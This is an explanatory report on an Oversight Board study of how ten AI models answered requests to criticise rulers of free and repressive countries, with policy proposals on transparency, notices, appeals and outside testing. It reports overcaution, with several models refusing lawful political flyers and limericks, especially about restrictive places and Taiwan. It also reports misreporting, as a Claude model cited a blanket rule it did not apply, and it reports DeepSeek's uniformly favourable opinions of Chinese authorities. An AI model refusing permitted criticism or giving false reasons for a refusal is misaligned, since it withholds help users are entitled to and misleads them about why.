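The Board counted a response as a refusal if the model declined openly or dodged the task, for example by writing a flyer that praised the target or stayed neutral, writing a limerick without any criticism, or listing arguments for yes and no without choosing. People labelled 1,090 responses, which the Board used to build seven automatic classifiers, one for each request. It then tested the classifiers on 390 new responses that two reviewers had labelled independently. The classifiers matched the human verdict 97% of the time.

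### Refusals of flyers and limericks

The models refused 14% of requests for critical flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) highlights the figure for China, which was 45%. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. The plausible range is wide, from 2.8 to 27, partly because the Board compared so few places.

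The average hides large differences between models.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

Claude Opus 4.1 refused often whichever place a request was about, including about 55% of requests about the permissive places. It and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored well on Anthropic's even-handedness test, but a test mainly about US politics could easily miss a difference in how a model treats requests about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

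Most models refused to write flyers more often than limericks. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of the Future of Free Speech, had found something similar when they gave eight models 512 lawful but controversial prompts. Most of the models were more willing to write an abstract argument than a social media post making the same case. The likely reason is that people can use a post or a flyer straight away.

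In their 2025 test, though, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that outright refusals had become rare, except from Alibaba's Qwen3. Their prompts concerned disputed issues, whereas the Board asked for attacks on particular rulers and governments. A model could therefore answer nearly every prompt in the 2025 test and still refuse to criticise the Saudi crown prince.

### Taiwan

Taiwan protects free speech well, but the models refused requests about it at the fifth-highest rate of the ten places, above the rate for one of the restrictive countries. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5%, compared with 7.5%.

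The Board's table on Taiwan seems to have some model names in the wrong rows. For instance, it lists a 25% refusal rate for Gemini 3 Flash, but according to the text this model refused none of these requests. The Claude figures match the text, and misplaced names don't affect the average across all ten models, which is about 24% for Taiwan and 11% for the other four.

The most plausible explanation for this difference seems to be that some models have learned to treat anything about Taiwan as sensitive. Taiwanese law can't explain the difference, and deference to Beijing is an unlikely reason, because the Chinese government would presumably welcome a flyer attacking Taiwan's president.

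### Opinions and violence

For the other requests, the type of government made no significant difference to how often the models refused. They refused requests involving violence 94% of the time for the permissive places and 92% for the restrictive ones, and they declined to give a yes-or-no opinion 41% of the time for both. Some of these opinion "refusals" were balanced answers of the kind developers want, so the 41% does not measure censorship. If the models had simply avoided the subject of repressive governments, they should also have refused more of the opinion questions about them.

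When the models did give an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, but also more likely to say there were no good reasons to join a protest against the restrictive ones. The second result may reflect concern about risk rather than sympathy for autocrats. The models' reasoning mentioned "risk" in 133 of the 232 answers against protesting in restrictive countries, compared with 18 of the 145 for permissive ones.

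The results for DeepSeek's models are harder to excuse. All 60 opinions that DeepSeek-V3.2 gave about Chinese authorities were favourable. DeepSeek-R1 was favourable in 84% of its answers about China and 2% of those about Turkey.

### Why a model's explanation is no evidence

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, and in one reply it wrote that it couldn't critique him "or any other political leader". But it wrote all five flyers against Trump and all five against King Charles, so the refusals can't have come from a rule that it applied to every leader.

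Gemini 3 Pro mentioned criminal penalties or lèse-majesté laws, which forbid insulting a monarch, in almost all of its responses about the Thai and Cambodian kings. This does not prove that Google built Thai law into the model, because a model has no record of its own training and generates an explanation as it generates any other text. So many articles mention the Thai king and lèse-majesté together that the model would probably cite the law whatever the real cause of a refusal was.

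### Three possible causes

The refusals could come from the models' training text. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in *Nature* in 2026, offers the best evidence that state-controlled media can influence a model this way. Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, a large public collection of training text, and found that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

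The researchers then gave Llama 2, an older model from Meta, extra training on 6,400 such documents. In nearly 80% of comparisons, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. If the training had no effect, the figure would have been about 50%. They couldn't retrain commercial models, so they asked them the same questions in two languages. Nine people who didn't know which answer was which judged the Chinese one more favourable 75% of the time. Across 37 countries, models also gave more favourable answers in the local language where the press was less free.

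This makes it plausible that censorship in one country can influence a model built in another, even if no government intended it. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) reports that the researchers found no evidence of deliberate attempts to influence chatbots. But the *Nature* study measured how favourable the answers were, mostly in languages other than English, while the Board counted refusals in English, so the study doesn't explain why Claude refused the flyer against Xi.

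Safety training may also explain the refusals. A developer that rewards a model for refusing dangerous requests may also teach it to refuse to write a flyer because the surrounding facts involve prison and police. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues argue that leading models probably learn from similar data, so differences in their behaviour must come largely from companies' design choices. Google's two models fit this argument, since they presumably learned from much of the same text, yet only Gemini 3 Pro refused requests about the restrictive countries. Nobody outside Google can check how much training data the two models share, because no developer discloses its data in full.

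The third possibility is a deliberate rule. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* notes that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. This may well explain DeepSeek's praise of Chinese authorities. But Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3 Pro refused to write flyers and limericks about restrictive countries about as often as DeepSeek's models did, so models from developers outside China can show the same pattern. Meta declined to comment on the findings, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not reply (Osmonbekov, 2026, *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate*). Nicolas Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the research, thinks careless testing could explain many of the refusals without any intent to censor (*An Export We Don't Want*).

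A tester could narrow down why a model refuses by asking it to mock the king of an invented kingdom, with and without mentioning a law against insulting him. If the model refuses only when the prompt mentions the law, it is reacting to the law and not to anything it has read about a real ruler. The test would not show who or what taught it to react that way.

### Objections to the study

The Board based its main finding on two wordings, one for the flyer and one for the limerick. Repeating each request five times shows how consistently a model responds to that wording, but not how it would respond to another. The Board also did not test ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini with the companies' own system prompts and filters, which is how most people use them. The developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

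Meta had no role in the research, and its model Llama 4 Maverick had one of the larger gaps between the two groups. Both facts weigh against any suspicion that the Board favoured Meta, whose competitors made most of the models.

The most serious objection is that the flyers could have endangered users. The flyer request began by stating that there was a protest in the country concerned. "There is a protest in Saudi Arabia" suggests that the user is there, where a flyer against the crown prince could lead to arrest. The Board warns that models might not help demonstrators in Brisbane who oppose events in China or Saudi Arabia, but it never requested a flyer for a protest in Brisbane. It should have done so, because more refusals there would be much stronger evidence that foreign laws limit speech in free countries.

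Refusing does little to protect even a user in Riyadh. Someone planning a protest there is almost certainly a better judge of the danger than the model, and can write a flyer without its help. The model could give a short warning, for example about printing names on the flyer, and then help. Refusing also takes the decision away from the person who bears the risk.

### Publishing requests and telling users

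Meta, Google and X publish reports on government requests to remove content. The Oversight Board wants AI developers to publish similar reports on how they respond to requests that affect a model's output, from training onwards.

The figures developers now publish on government requests are mostly about user data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for content and 620 for other data in the first half of 2026. Anthropic reported 2 and 20, respectively, for the second half of 2025. Neither company's figures cover requests to change what a model writes. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* comes closer because it covers orders to act against illegal content, of which OpenAI received none that year. But it counts only legally binding orders from EU countries, so it would not include a letter like the one Missouri's attorney general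 sent about rankings of presidents.

Even a report that included such letters would need to do more than count them. Counting works tolerably for a platform because most requests concern particular posts or accounts, but one request to a developer could change millions of answers.

Such a report would also miss anything a model picked up from its training data, since no official asked for it. A developer could truthfully report no requests even if its model refused to write most flyers against foreign autocrats. The developer would have to run a test like the Board's before each release to find that problem, and publish the results by country.

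Telling users about a restriction is harder for a developer than for a platform. At the Board's urging, Meta now tells people when it has removed their post because of a government request, and names the government body unless the law forbids it. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) states that nearly everyone whose content Meta restricts for breaking local law now gets a notice. Meta can do this because an employee or a program recorded the reason for the restriction. A developer has such a record only when a separate filter blocks an answer. When the model itself refuses, the developer may not know why, and a notice written by the model could give a made-up reason.

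A developer could still make its notices more accurate. It could train its model to decline without citing policies, and have the app show a legal reason only when a filter has applied one. In other cases, the app could tell the user that no known law or company rule requires the refusal. This would embarrass the company a little, but users would know that rephrasing might work.

### Blocking an answer in one country

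When a country bans a post, a platform can hide it there and leave it visible everywhere else. This limits the damage from a repressive law, but it doesn't help people in that country.

To copy this, a developer would have to train its model to write the flyer against the Thai king, then add a filter that blocks the flyer for users in Thailand. In its own app, the developer can estimate where a user is. But when another company builds an app on the model, requests from users in Bangkok and Brisbane may arrive from the same server, and the developer would depend on that company to apply the filter. The method does not work for models that people can download, such as Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek's models.

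A filter limited to Thailand would be better for the demonstrator in Brisbane than a refusal built into the model. The filter would also give the developer a record to base a notice on. But a filter is easy to extend. Once a company has built one for Thailand, it can no longer tell Turkey or Cambodia that it has no way to comply.

### Appeals and independent testing

Facebook can correct a mistaken removal by restoring the post, and sometimes one correction fixes many mistakes. Meta once wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of banned images, and its software automatically removed copies. Taking the cartoon out of the bank stops those removals.

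A model has no such entry to delete, so if a user wins an appeal about a flyer, the developer may have to wait for the next version to prevent the same refusal, and by then the protest is over. The user would do better to try another model, since Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer the Board requested. AI developers can more easily adopt appeals for suspended accounts, because they can reverse a single suspension. OpenAI's EU report states that users may challenge certain moderation decisions, as the Digital Services Act requires.

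Complaints about refusals could still help other users. In February 2024 Meta received more than 7 million appeals from people whose posts it had removed under its rules on hateful conduct, and 80% of those people chose to add an explanation. A developer could let users mark a refusal as mistaken and say why, then publish which countries and subjects drew the most complaints. It would have to guard against campaigns that file complaints in bulk.

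Outside review may be the social media practice that transfers best to AI models. The Board tested all ten models through ordinary commercial access, without needing any company's permission, and others can repeat the test on newer models. But to find the cause of a refusal, reviewers would need access to the training data, the instructions for safety training and any filters. They would also need developers to promise, as Meta has, to answer by a deadline.

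In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Suzanne Nossel, another Board member, calls for independent oversight of Claude and complains that Anthropic's document is about "vibes, not rights". The Board has an interest in such proposals because it hopes to work with more technology companies. When it published its five-year review in December 2025, no other social media platform had adopted independent oversight of this kind, so AI developers may not volunteer for it either.

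The Board's power to make binding rulings on single posts would be of little use here, because a ruling on one answer doesn't determine what the model will write next time. A developer could instead agree to be bound by a standard, for example that its model must help equally with criticism of any government. GPT-5.2 would nearly have met that standard, with refusal rates of 23% and 24%, even though it refused almost a quarter of requests to criticise a government. The standard would therefore need to limit both total refusals and the gap between countries.
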